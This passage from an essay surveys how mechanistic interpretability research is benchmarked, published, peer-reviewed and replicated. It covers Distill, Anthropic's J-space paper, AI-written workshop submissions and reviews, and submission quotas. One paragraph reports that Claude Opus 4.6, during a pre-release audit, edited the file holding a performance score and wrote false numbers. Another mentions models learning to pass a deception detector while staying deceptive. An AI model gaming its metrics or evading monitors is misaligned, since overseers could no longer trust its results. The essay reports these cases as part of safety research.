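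Even so, computing power affects who takes part. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a competition based on the benchmark attracted only four teams, with ten methods. One team did well by averaging the scores of several existing methods, but submitted results for only the two smallest models. Arad and colleagues think such gaps could be due to limited memory or computing time. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries for a model with 27 billion parameters, which helps groups that have the hardware to run it.

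### Rewarding what is easy to score

The competition also showed how a high score can mislead. The team that entered the feature-finding half raised the success rate for countries on Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent by using nonlinear functions, where distributed alignment search uses linear directions. Arad and colleagues warn that such functions are flexible enough to find almost anything, including information that the model doesn't have. The method may therefore have learned about countries itself. A simpler version that was less able to do this scored about the same, which is mildly reassuring, but a better test would be whether the method still succeeds on a model that doesn't contain the answer.

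Automatic grades for feature explanations have a similar weakness. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), they don't separate a trained language model from one with random parameters. A feature can therefore be easy to describe without being anything the model learned. Lieberum and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and McDougall and colleagues repeated the warning almost word for word a year later.

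Using several scores and private test questions makes a benchmark harder to game, but doesn't help if the benchmark omits what people most want to know. For example, the circuit half of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores how well methods locate a computation, but a researcher could find exactly the right components without knowing what they do.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for that missing step, in which AI agents explain what a circuit's components do and how they work together. It uses InterpBench, an earlier set of models with known circuits, because grading an explanation requires knowing the right one. Mueller and colleagues note that the tasks in such models are relatively simple, since people designed the circuits by hand. Nobody has a comparable reference explanation for a circuit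 that a large model learned by itself.

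## Publishing results early and outside journals

Scientists in most fields publish in journals, where other specialists review each manuscript before an editor accepts it. Many interpretability researchers skip this step, at least at first, and put their findings on a website, a forum or a public archive. Others can use a result months sooner, but they have to judge for themselves whether it is right.

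### Distill

Distill was an online machine learning journal that launched in 2017, with Chris Olah among its editors. Its founders believed that researchers neglected clear explanations and interactive diagrams because universities didn't treat them as real publications. Researchers could get academic credit for such work if a journal published it.

Each Distill article had its own GitHub repository, where readers could follow changes to the draft, read the discussion between authors and reviewers, and send in corrections after publication. Some articles came with notebooks, pages of code that run in a browser, so readers could try a new experiment within minutes. Distill (2018) reported in an editorial that over 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3 per cent of those who viewed the articles that had them.

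By then Distill had published only 12 papers. Its editors were volunteers with research jobs. They could spend as much as 80 hours helping with a single article, and then had to decide whether to accept it. The editors also wrote for the journal themselves, which led critics to accuse it of promoting its own people.

In July 2021 Distill's editors, who were burnt out, announced a break of at least a year. They wrote that the journal's founding theory had been wrong, because open-minded institutions gave credit for good work wherever it appeared and traditional ones weren't impressed by a new journal (Distill, 2021).

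Olah, Nick Cammarata and two colleagues, who drafted the announcement, argued that most researchers would do better to publish their papers themselves, which is fast and allows any format. An author who asks colleagues for comments wants them quickly, but a journal's reviewers gain nothing by hurrying. Most papers are likely to be read only by the few researchers whom a journal would ask to review them. The four also doubted that review catches many errors, and suspected it would catch more if reviewers concentrated on important and controversial papers.

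Distill's history is good evidence that volunteers can't give every author 50 hours of help. Editors at ordinary journals don't try to give that much help, so Distill's history is weaker evidence against those journals.

### Anthropic's own website

Anthropic's team started the Transformer Circuits Thread five months after Distill's announcement, and explains there that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill. The site has long papers, exercises, rough recorded talks and informal notes. In May 2023 the team also began posting collections of small results, called Circuits Updates, and it had published five by March 2024.

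A short note can be useful even when its results are unfinished. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) presents preliminary findings about spurious connections that appear between features because they share neurons. The researchers mention that avoiding these connections was their team's main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain only one prompt at a time. From this, outsiders who want to explain a model's behaviour in general can learn which problem to solve first.

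The drawback is that Anthropic alone decides what goes on the site.

### Forums and preprints

Researchers without a well-known website have often posted their results on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers interested in AI, and its sister site for safety research, the Alignment Forum. Readers comment on posts, sometimes within hours. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) say that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops.

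The other main channel is arXiv, a free archive where researchers post manuscripts, called preprints, before any journal has reviewed them. A preprint reaches more academics than a forum post. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) warn that universities usually don't count blog posts as research, however good they are.

Informal publication helped researchers share early results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic published its toy-network study of superposition in September 2022. Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the company Conjecture, followed it up with a forum post that used an SAE to recover known features from simulated data. The method struggled on real models, so journal reviewers would probably have asked for stronger results before accepting the work.

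Other researchers tried it anyway. A replication post, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reports success with the simulated data and provides free code, because Conjecture's code was proprietary. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had also reproduced the result. He was the first author of Anthropic's October 2023 paper on SAEs, which came out only 13 months after the toy-network study and made many researchers enthusiastic about SAEs.

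### How much time it saves

A preprint can make a paper available months before its reviewed version. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a preprint in January 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the reviewed version in September, eight months later.

An eight-month wait for journal publication can make a list of open problems out of date. During those eight months, Anthropic published its method for tracing circuits and released circuit-tracer. Anyone who waited for the journal version would have chosen a research topic from a list that predated both.

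Another group's paper on SAEs was in circulation by October 2023 and appeared at a conference in May 2024, at least seven months later. Two cases are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that early publication gets results to readers more than half a year sooner. Authors use part of that time to improve their papers.

Early publication also leaves readers to sort the good papers from the bad themselves. Reading all 801 manuscripts submitted to the field's 2026 workshop, at an hour each, would take 20 working weeks, so most people will instead read papers from famous authors or companies.

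### Comments published beside the paper

Anthropic has sometimes published outside comments with its papers, an idea it took partly from Distill. For "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), the team invited comments from researchers who had already discussed the early results with them, and published the responses below the paper.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced every plot in two of the main sections and reported that the conditions under which superposition appears depend heavily on the activation function, which in Anthropic's version turns negative numbers into zero. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, reproduced the same two sections and exactly solved the smallest case, in which the network has one number to hold two concepts. He found a solution that the paper had missed: when both concepts are important and often present, the network can give each a weight of about 1/√2, so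 that it can't tell them apart.

This checking was substantive and added to the result, but the study was unusually easy to check because its networks were tiny and its code was public.

In July 2026 Anthropic did something similar for a much harder paper. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to find patterns in a model's activations, each linked to a word. The paper calls these patterns the J-space and compares it to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that the rest of the brain can access. According to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude still wrote fluently when researchers removed the active contents of its J-space, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to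 nearly zero.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three invited responses, which Anthropic published separately from the paper. The first is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. They exchanged drafts and questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June, while Anthropic was still revising the paper.

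In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the theory requires information to enter the workspace all at once or not at all, and that the paper hadn't shown this. A later analysis found that when a prompt is ambiguous, the model's early layers represent the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers switches abruptly to one interpretation. They also thought Anthropic's estimate of 25 simultaneous concepts was high compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 were facets of the same idea, and that the J-space holds about six separate ideas.

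A good journal reviewer would have asked for the same sort of evidence. The paper came out on 6 July, roughly six weeks after the exchange began, whereas a journal might have taken several months.

Neel Nanda wrote another of the responses and reproduced the central claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He was convinced that models store intermediate results in something like the J-space. He was less sure about its detailed properties, some of which might not hold in other models, and he expected the lens to raise many false alarms in practice. About ten short prompts seem to be enough to compute the lens, which makes checking easier for people with less computing power. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

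Invited comments are an imperfect substitute for peer review, because Anthropic chose the commentators and none of them could have stopped the paper from appearing. Nanda also disclosed that he already suspected such a space existed, so he needed little persuading. Leading neuroscientists will read a draft from Anthropic, but a student with an equally good result would struggle to get their attention.

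### Findings that only the company can check

The main experiments on the J-space used Claude, a closed model, so outsiders can't check what Anthropic says it found there. Anthropic released code for the method and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration using open-weight models, which lets outsiders check whether the lens works.

One of those findings comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. The lens picked up "manipulation" while the model was writing the false numbers. The lens could be very useful for catching dishonest models, but its usefulness is hard to judge from a single example. An outsider would want to know how often "manipulation" appears when the model is behaving well, and how many other episodes Anthropic examined before choosing this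 one.

Nanda's replication doesn't answer either question because he used a different model. A journal's reviewers couldn't have answered them either, unless Anthropic had given them access to its model. So the questions remain unanswered more because the model is secret than because the results were published early. But informal publication does remove one opportunity for somebody to demand the missing figures.

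### Two communities

Forum publishing also separated mechanistic interpretability from older research on the same subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace that research to about 2016, when language researchers began to publish detailed studies of what neural networks had learned about grammar. A specialist workshop for this research, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018. By 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, had given interpretability its own track.

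Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer. His approach was new among people who studied images. But when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had already been using probes and studying individual neurons in such models for years.

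Many of the people who joined him came from outside language research because they worried about the dangers of AI. They read each other's forum posts, while established language researchers read conference papers, and neither group noticed much of the other's work. Popular guides for newcomers started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. Some established researchers complained publicly. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

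Reinvention wastes effort and can repeat old mistakes. By 2018, researchers had noticed that in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025, researchers found a similar weakness in the automatic scores for explanations of SAE features. Someone who knew the history of probing would have had good reason to test for it much earlier.

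Credit was also misplaced. Nanda attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had used it in 2020. He also classed the technique as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic. By 2024, "mechanistic" could describe research into what causes a model's outputs, any study of a model's internals, all interpretability research, or simply work by members of the newer community.

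Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the older community's side, and much of their evidence of the quarrel is social media posts. But they consulted Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They also acknowledge that ACL's former preprint policy discouraged the newcomers from submitting papers there.

The two groups have since moved closer together. Many researchers from the older group now call their own work mechanistic, and in 2025 BlackboxNLP ran the competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

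### Enthusiasm before testing

Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the whole field often focuses on work from Anthropic. They cite 11 papers and posts that followed the company's October 2023 paper on SAEs within about a year, including Google DeepMind's expensive Gemma Scope. The benchmarks that systematically compared SAEs with simpler methods came out only in 2025.

Doing the comparisons first would have taken less work. But formal review might not have changed the order of events, since a major conference accepted a similar paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024. Early publication probably brought the enthusiasm sooner, and may have brought the disappointment sooner too.

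### The argument for withholding results

Some people in AI safety think certain results shouldn't be public at all. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their 2023 post because several people were worried that interpretability would help developers improve models' capabilities faster than their safety.

The argument's premise is that engineers can improve a system more easily if they understand it. An interpretability result might suggest a better design directly, inspire somebody else to look for one, or give developers a quicker way to check whether a change in training worked. Hobbhahn and Chan also think the results most useful for safety will likely be the most useful for capabilities. A widely read paper will mostly reach people who care more about capabilities than safety, and its authors can't take it back.

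They gave reasons for publishing as well. Making AI safe probably requires many people to build on each other's work, and newcomers can't do that if the best results circulate only among friends. Researchers also explain their findings better and check them more carefully when they know strangers will read them.

There was little evidence of harm in 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They knew of two papers on capabilities that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers who wrote them confirmed this. A paper on H3, a design that replaced most of a language model's attention with a method that needs less computation, had helped prompt the discussion. But one of the two wrote in a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study* that the H3 paper shouldn't change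 people's minds much either way.

Ordinary analysis may have helped capabilities more than these examples suggest. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. It uses this to defend interpretability, but someone could use the same point to argue for secrecy.

Past papers may also be a poor guide to the risks of future ones, because a few findings have most of the impact. Five harmless papers are little evidence that a sixth will be harmless if it explains how to build a much more efficient network. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. An author could show a fundamental discovery to a few trusted people first. A paper that reports one more circuit carries very little risk. Probes also seem fairly safe to publish, because they rarely have major implications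 for how to build a model.

The people they consulted disagreed about publishing. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results only among its members. Lucius Bushnaq thought current methods were too weak to be dangerous. He expected them to become dangerous if researchers understood language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he believed safety would require roughly that level of understanding.

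Nanda wanted a large, open field and cared more about which projects people chose than about whether they published the results. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researchers should usually have worked on something else. He advised beginners not to worry about this, because an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to produce a dangerous discovery.

One commenter argued that publishing helps interpretability far more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interpretability researchers produce 100 useful results a year and capabilities researchers produce 10,000. A new result that helps both groups equally then adds 1 per cent to a year's progress in interpretability and 0.01 per cent to a year's progress in capabilities. This is a strong argument for publishing ordinary results, but it doesn't cover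 a rare discovery that is worth thousands of ordinary ones to people who build models.

Another commenter, under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, admired Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits but thought publishing them had probably been "pretty harmful". He preferred to keep results within a single research group. When Nanda asked about the benefit of attracting good researchers, he suggested invitation-only workshops as a safer way to recruit them. Such workshops would have excluded most of the students and academics who have since joined the field, and who would probably have published on other topics instead. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne argued that his colleagues write papers for a living and might as well write them about interpretability.

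Withholding results also works badly when the researchers' employer builds frontier models. If Anthropic kept a result secret, its own developers could still use it, and only its competitors and outside safety researchers would lose access. Anthropic was fairly open with the Jacobian lens and released its code on the same day as the paper.

Hobbhahn and Chan's post also mentions the risk that developers can train models against a public method for detecting deception, and that a model may learn to pass the test while remaining deceptive. This risk looks more pressing now than it did in 2023. Anthropic has already shown that training can change the contents of Claude's J-space, which it did to improve the model's behaviour. Secrecy might keep other companies from misusing such a technique, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company that invented it had misused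 it.

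## Peer review at workshops, conferences and journals

Researchers can submit a paper for formal review at a workshop, a conference or a journal. A workshop is a short meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers and a quicker review. The field's main workshop, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, began at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. The announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, presents it as a belated sign that the subject was gaining academic legitimacy. The workshop moved to NeurIPS in 2025 and returned to ICML in Seoul in July 2026.

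### From submission to decision

Review works in roughly the same way at all these venues. Authors upload anonymous manuscripts, and the organisers reject any that break the rules, which is called desk rejection. Several reviewers, mostly researchers with papers of their own, read, comment on and score each remaining manuscript. At a conference the authors can usually reply, and reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

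The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) received 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers desk-rejected 779 of these, and authors withdrew 5,042. The conference's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, just over four each. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4 per cent of all submissions and 39 per cent of those that reached a decision.

Workshops review papers faster. The 2026 interpretability workshop at ICML took submissions until 8 May and announced its decisions on 12 June (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). The workshop is also non-archival, so acceptance doesn't count as final publication and researchers can send the same paper to a conference.

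Journals have no annual submission deadline. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published the *Open Problems* review. According to TMLR's *AE Guide*, an editor has a week to decide whether a manuscript is suitable and handles 12 manuscripts a year by default. Anyone can read TMLR's reviews and discussions.

### What a reviewer can check

According to ICLR, reviewers judge a paper's correctness and significance. Correctness is mostly objective, but checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance is a matter of taste, which varies a lot among interpretability researchers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, for example, planned the 2026 workshop partly as a debate between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. A reviewer from one camp may judge a correct paper from the other to be insignificant.

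Correctness is also unusually hard to judge in this field because so much of the evidence consists of persuasive examples. Suppose a paper claims that a feature represents deception and prints five passages about lying that activate it strongly. If the feature is active on 1,000 passages and 300 of them are about lying, the authors could fill several pages with convincing examples, but a random sample of 20 would contain about 14 that had nothing to do with lying. Reviewers see only the passages the authors chose to print, so a random sample is the most useful thing to request.

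A careful reader can find other weaknesses just by reading the paper. The researchers may not have changed the feature and measured what happened, or they may not have tried the same thing with random features or a simple probe. The title may refer to language models in general when the experiments used only GPT-2.

Some mistakes don't show in a manuscript. For example, a reviewer would have had to run the code to notice the silent bugs that followed Hugging Face's 2025 software update. Reviewers can't run the code if the experiments used a closed model.

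The organisers of the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop tried to discourage overclaiming. They welcomed inconclusive results from authors who were clear about their work's weaknesses, and warned that they would reject papers that played down or left out significant limitations (*Reminder*, 2025). This is a good rule for a field that relies on examples, but reviewers can enforce it only when they can guess what the authors left out.

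### Whether review improves papers

ICLR says that one purpose of review is to improve papers. Researchers who expect criticism have a reason to make their work more robust beforehand, and reviewers can point out remaining problems. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* also claims that reviews are more constructive and of higher quality when the public can read them. Both claims are plausible, but they are the opinions of people who run review systems. The editors of Distill, who had also run one, doubted that review catches many errors.

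Nobody seems to have tested whether peer review improves interpretability papers. The test wouldn't be very hard, because many papers have both a preprint from before review and a final version. Experts could rate both without knowing which was which, and the public reviews would show which changes the reviewers had asked for. The comparison would still miss improvements authors made before submission because they expected criticism, and it would wrongly credit reviewers with improvements authors would have made anyway.

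There is better evidence that reviewers can sort papers by quality than that they can improve them, and much of the evidence on sorting comes from the 2026 workshop.

### The workshop that ICML turned down

A committee had to approve the workshop itself, because conferences have room for only some of the workshops that people propose. ICML reportedly rejected it on what Amodei called "seemingly pretextual grounds", and he cited the rejection as a sign of resistance among academics. If the reports were true, he thought the decision was shortsighted and self-defeating, because academics in AI were looking for ways to stay relevant.

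Amodei was repeating what others had told him, and he didn't say who they were or what grounds ICML had given. The workshop wasn't held at ICML in 2025, which fits the reports. But neither the organisers nor ICML appears to have published an account of the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the grounds were a pretext.

There is some evidence against hostility to interpretability as a whole. ICML 2025 hosted the Actionable Interpretability Workshop, which covered practical uses of interpretability and comparisons with alternatives such as prompting, and ICML accepted the mechanistic interpretability workshop again a year later. The committee might have wanted only one workshop on the subject.

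Ordinary competition could also explain the rejection. ICLR, a separate conference, received 122 workshop proposals in 2025 and 151 in 2026, and its committee tried to avoid choosing several workshops with the same topics, speakers or organisers. If ICML had a similar policy, it could have rejected a popular workshop without anyone objecting to the research. This is a guess, and some ICML committee members may still have disliked the newer mechanistic community, given its quarrel with established researchers over credit.

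### The 801 manuscripts of 2026

When the workshop returned to ICML, submissions had more than doubled in seven months. The programme chairs, Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, read hundreds of abstracts. All three are experts in the subject, but they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims. They suspected that AI had written many of the papers, so they ran every submission and review from all three workshops through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text.

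| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 |
| Submissions with a single author | 9% | 24% |
| Submissions whose first author sent more than one | 6% | 19% |
| Reviews with at least one passage flagged as AI-written | almost none | 50% |
| Reviews flagged throughout | almost none | 17% |

One person was the first author of six submissions in 2026. Papers by solo authors or by first authors who submitted several looked more AI-written than the rest.

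Before the reviewers started, the chairs screened all 801 papers for abstracts that looked heavily AI-written and for references to work that doesn't exist. A chair then read every flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected 59 papers, or 7 per cent, and only for an incomprehensible abstract or flagrantly invented references. Many more poor papers reached the reviewers, who complained about having to spend time on them.

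The reviewers nevertheless sorted the papers fairly well, if AI-written prose is a sign of careless work. Over 90 per cent of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written. Rejected papers had more flagged text, and heavily AI-written papers were much less likely to be accepted. But the reviewers may have been reacting partly to the style, in which case they would also have marked down a good experiment that a chatbot had written up.

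The chairs then compared the scores that heavily AI-written papers received in AI-written and human-written reviews. The average was 3.82 in reviews that Pangram confidently classed as AI-written and 3.08 in human-written reviews. The two groups of reviews didn't cover exactly the same papers, so the AI-written ones might have happened to cover better work. To rule this out, the chairs took the 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. On the same paper, scores in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average, and all four component ratings were also higher.

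The paired comparison is the more convincing of the two because it compares reviews of the same paper, though the reviewers still differ. Those who let a chatbot write their reviews may be less careful or more generous than their colleagues, and might have given high scores without its help. Twenty-four papers is also a small sample. An experiment could settle whether AI assistance raises scores by giving the same reviewers assistance on a random half of their papers.

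### How the detector works

Pangram splits a text into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. The workshop chairs took this procedure from NeurIPS's position-paper track, which publishes arguments about the field rather than experiments. NeurIPS (2026) warns that a score of 100 per cent means that Pangram flagged every window as likely to contain some AI-written text, not that AI wrote all of the text.

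Most reviews are only a few windows long, so misclassifying one window can change a review's score a great deal. Scores also depend on the length of the windows. With normal windows, 42.7 per cent of the 2026 position papers scored 90 per cent or more, but with windows of about 100 words only 12.7 per cent did. Shorter windows are better at locating AI-written passages but miss more of them. When the track's organisers had ChatGPT write ten papers, all ten scored 100 per cent with the normal windows, but only seven reached 90 per cent with the shorter ones.

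Pangram seems to rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. NeurIPS cites audits that found a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored 50 per cent or higher, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be nearly 2 per cent. The organisers also had an AI model edit ten passages to varying degrees, and Pangram flagged none that the model had only proofread or lightly polished.

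Some caution is reasonable, because earlier AI text detectors were poor. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* mentions a 2023 paper that tested 14 of them, though not Pangram, and found them "neither accurate nor reliable". A newer study found Pangram and its commercial rivals far better. Pangram gave the workshop chairs free use of its software, which is a small conflict of interest.

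Big conferences have a similar problem. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reports that 21 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 (15,899) were entirely AI-generated. This figure is the company's own and also advertises its product.

### More researchers or cheaper writing

The chairs think the workshop's growth came both from new researchers and from AI making papers easier to produce, but they didn't try to separate the two.

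Pangram scores can't show whether a person or an AI did the research, because Pangram measures only how the text was written. A doctoral student might spend six months on experiments and have Claude write the paper because her English is weak. Someone else might ask an agent for an interpretability paper and submit the result an hour later. Both papers could score 100 per cent. A low score doesn't prove that a person did the research either, since someone can write up in their own words an experiment that an agent designed and ran.

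Single-author submissions rose from about 13 in 2024 to 192 in 2026, which accounts for about 27 per cent of the total growth. Submissions with two or more authors rose from about 130 to 609 over the same two years, nearly a fivefold increase. This suggests that solo papers aren't the main cause of the growth. But AI may have increased the output of groups too, and a team that used to finish one paper a year might now finish three.

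Counting people would work better than counting papers. If the chairs published the number of different authors at each workshop, and how many had worked on interpretability before, others could estimate how much of the increase came from newcomers. Even then, AI would have enabled some of the newcomers to write their first paper.

### Too few reviewers

In their August 2025 call for papers, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) told its mailing list that they needed reviewers, and two weeks later they were still asking for more. They asked first authors to volunteer but didn't require it. In 2026, 742 papers remained after desk rejection. Assuming a modest three reviews per paper, they would have needed 2,226 reviews, or more than seven from each of the roughly 300 people who may work in the field full-time.

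Journals have the same difficulty. TMLR had 2,026 reviewers, down from 2,098 a year earlier, while monthly submissions rose from about 100 to 150, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). The journal had doubled its number of editors to 418, but editors mainly organise reviews that other people write.

ICLR blames fast growth, because beginners join the field faster than people become experts. A beginner may not recognise a common mistake in an experiment, or know that someone published the same idea years ago. AI makes this worse because people can use it to produce something that looks like a paper even if they couldn't check any of its claims. The chairs of COLM, another conference, call such work in interpretability "slopterpretability".

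### Naming the authors of rejected papers

Most conferences publish authors' names only if they accept the paper. The workshop chairs suggest publishing all submitting authors' names after the decisions, even if their papers are rejected, so that authors are publicly accountable for whatever they submit. They also suggest publishing the results of automatic checks, such as detection scores and invented references, so that people who repeatedly submit bad work would get a reputation for it.

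ICLR has publicly named authors since it began open reviewing, and it still found invented references in many of its 2026 submissions. There might have been even more without naming, but naming isn't enough to prevent them. The threat of being named works on researchers who have a reputation to protect, and a reader of the chairs' analysis thought that 95 per cent of authors in the current flood of submissions don't have one.

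Publishing detection scores seems riskier. ICLR's software for finding invented references raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each case before the organisers rejected a paper. If a workshop published results like these without checking them, a false alarm could harm a student's reputation for years.

Names are also much safer to publish once there is no longer a decision to influence, and the chairs' proposal covers only authors' names. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for peer review, and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. The organisers reset the scores, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs.

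### Limits on submissions

TMLR's single-author submissions increased 13-fold in a year, and the journal now gives every author an annual quota. A fixed number of papers per person would treat a paper with nine authors like a paper with one, and students couldn't submit joint work with a supervisor who had reached the limit. Dividing each paper equally among its authors' quotas avoids this, but rewards people for adding names.

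Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, looks for a rule between the two. He starts from a model of credit in which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of 1/Hₐ, where

Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a.

The lead author of a two-person paper therefore gets two thirds of the credit. If the paper also uses 1/Hₐ of each author's quota, adding false co-authors reduces the lead author's credit and quota use by the same proportion, so the lead author gains nothing. If quota use fell faster than credit, the lead author would gain by adding them.

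TMLR chose a more generous version, which lets an author submit two solo papers a year, or nine papers if each has nine authors. The table shows the result under each rule if someone entitled to two solo papers adds eight false co-authors to every paper and remains the lead author. Two solo papers without false co-authors would earn 2 units of credit.

| Rule | Cost of a nine-author paper | Papers allowed | Lead author's credit |
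|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Shah's harmonic rule | 0.35 | 5 | 1.8 |
| TMLR's quota | 0.22 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Cost divided equally | 0.11 | 18 | 6.4 |

So padding the author list can benefit submitters at TMLR, and Shah acknowledges that settings this generous don't protect against it. In practice, padding would need willing accomplices, because each paper uses up the quota of everyone named on it. Nine people who put all their names on every paper could submit nine papers in total, compared with 18 if they worked alone. Padding avoids this loss only if the added co-authors weren't going to submit anything themselves.

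TMLR's quota also helps address the shortage of reviewers, because active reviewers and editors get twice the allowance.

A quota would have helped the interpretability workshop less, because 81 per cent of its 2026 papers came from first authors who submitted only one. A limit of two would have stopped four of the six papers from the most prolific person.

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may have no author qualified to review for the conference. The 20-paper limit will affect hardly anyone, because fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had more than 20 the year before.

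The second limit matters more. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and reviewers accepted these papers at about half the rate of those with an author on the programme committee. ICLR also says it desk-rejected a quarter of the papers with no qualified reviewer. That would be nearly 1,000 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections it reported for the whole conference, so the two figures must measure different things.

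ICLR admits that the rule could hurt established scientists from other fields, and that qualified reviewers could sell or give away their names as co-authors. Early signs aren't encouraging. The blog post *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* reports that ICLR received over 60,000 abstracts. Many will never become full papers, but if they all did and each got four reviews, the 18,054 reviewers of 2026 would have to write about 13 each.

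### Rejecting AI-written prose

The position-paper track at NeurIPS went further than the workshop and banned the use of AI to write submissions, except for copy-editing. Its organisers desk-rejected 178 papers, 18.4 per cent of the total, and asked for evidence that humans had written another 123. Acceptable evidence included a version history showing the paper before and after the AI's edits.

The organisers argue that prose of this kind makes reviewers do the checking that authors should have done. This argument is strong for position papers, which consist almost entirely of reasoning, but weaker for interpretability papers whose value lies in an experiment. The ban would also penalise students with weak English along with people who did no work. The workshop's rule of rejecting only incomprehensible or invented work seems fairer, though it leaves reviewers with more to read.

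### Reproducibility as a criterion

The 2025 workshop told authors that it would evaluate papers for reproducibility, and strongly encouraged them to share code, models and data. Of these remedies, this one deals most directly with what reviewers can't see, because a reviewer with the code could draw the random sample of passages that the authors didn't print.

Few reviewers will have time to run submitted code. The workshop had five weeks for everything in 2026, and getting someone else's experiment to run can take days. In practice, authors may get credit under the criterion for providing code whether or not anybody runs it. Code can also reproduce a misleading example perfectly. If reviewers applied the criterion strictly, they would have to reject most work on closed models, including some of the most important results on frontier systems.

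AI agents might rerun the experiments. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes MechEvalAgent, an unfinished system that checks interpretability research done by other agents. It tests whether the work followed its plan, whether rerunning the experiments gives the same results, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Interpretability is unusually well suited to automated checking because every experiment runs on a computer and researchers can test a finding by changing the model.

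The generous scores in AI-written reviews are a reason not to let AI systems decide which papers to accept. Using them to rerun a paper's code is safer, because a person can check whether the numbers match those in the paper.

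## How replications corrected published findings

A replication can expose errors that no reviewer could see in the manuscript. It may repeat the original work exactly or test the same claim with new code and other models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best example, because researchers had high hopes for them in 2023 and several groups have since tested those hopes.

### The claims of 2023

Two papers made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) appeared in September, and Anthropic's paper followed in October. Both reported features with one clear meaning, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. As a check, Anthropic also tested a one-layer model with random parameters and found that short descriptions fitted its features less well than the trained model's.

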